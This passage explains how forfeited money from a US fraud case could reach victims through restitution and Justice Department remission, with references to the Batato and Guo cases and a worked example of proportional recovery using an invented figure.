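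Prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture action, a lawsuit against the property that requires no conviction. The owner may contest it, but a court can dismiss the claim of someone who is staying out of the United States to avoid prosecution. A federal appeals court applied this rule in *United States v. Batato* (2016) to Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, while he fought extradition from New Zealand. The rule does not apply to people in custody in another country for criminal conduct there, so it might matter whether Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit are in prison or on bail, and why.

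### How money would reach the victims

Forfeited money belongs to the government, and victims have no automatic right to it. It can reach them through restitution or remission.

In fraud cases, federal law generally requires the judge to order restitution of the victims' full losses as part of the sentence, whatever the defendant can afford. The judge can make each convicted defendant liable for the whole amount, so the restriction in *Honeycutt* doesn't necessarily protect a defendant from owing all of it. The government can try to collect for at least 20 years, and time in prison extends that period. But victims would recover little of a $129 million order if the defendants had only $2 million that anyone could find.

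The Justice Department, not the court, decides whether to grant remission. A victim files a petition with evidence of its loss, and the department can pay the victim from forfeited property. The victim must not have knowingly contributed to the crime, and the department subtracts any compensation the victim has already received. Officials can also transfer forfeited money to the court to pay restitution, so that victims don't have to file a separate petition.

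The same Manhattan prosecutors' office is using remission in its fraud case against Miles Guo, an exiled Chinese businessman. Police arrested Guo in March 2023, and a jury convicted him in July 2024. The court entered a preliminary forfeiture order in August 2025, according to *United States v. Ho Wan Kwok*, a Department of Justice notice to victims that uses another of Guo's names. That was 29 months after his arrest, with no wait for extradition. The government said it would evaluate victims' petitions if the court entered a final order, which normally requires the court to resolve other people's claims to the property first.

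If the authorities recovered $12.9 million (an invented figure) in the Manhattan case and the victims' losses came to exactly $129 million, a proportional split would give each victim 10% of its loss. The Missouri hospital system, which allegedly lost $4,829,580, would receive $482,958. The British company would receive about $1.16 million and the Rhode Island bank about $268,000.

How much each company recovers depends on which companies file petitions. Some might not want to document how an impostor deceived them, or might decide that recovering a tenth of their loss is not worth the legal fees. If only the six companies with itemised losses applied, and the department distributed the whole $12.9 million among them, each would recover about 40% of its loss, and the hospital system's share would rise to about $1.95 million.

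Who receives the money also depends on when it is found. If a bank had frozen the hospital system's wire on the first day and returned it, the hospital system would have recovered all $4,829,580. If investigators had found the same money two years later in a wallet that held funds from several companies, it would probably have gone into the common pool. When money from victims of the same fraud is mixed, courts tend to prefer dividing it proportionally, because which company's money survived is largely a matter of luck.

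Insurance could reduce what the hospital system keeps. If its insurer had already paid it $4 million, its uncompensated loss would be only $829,580. The insurer could claim its $4 million in restitution, but only after all the victims had received what the court ordered for them.
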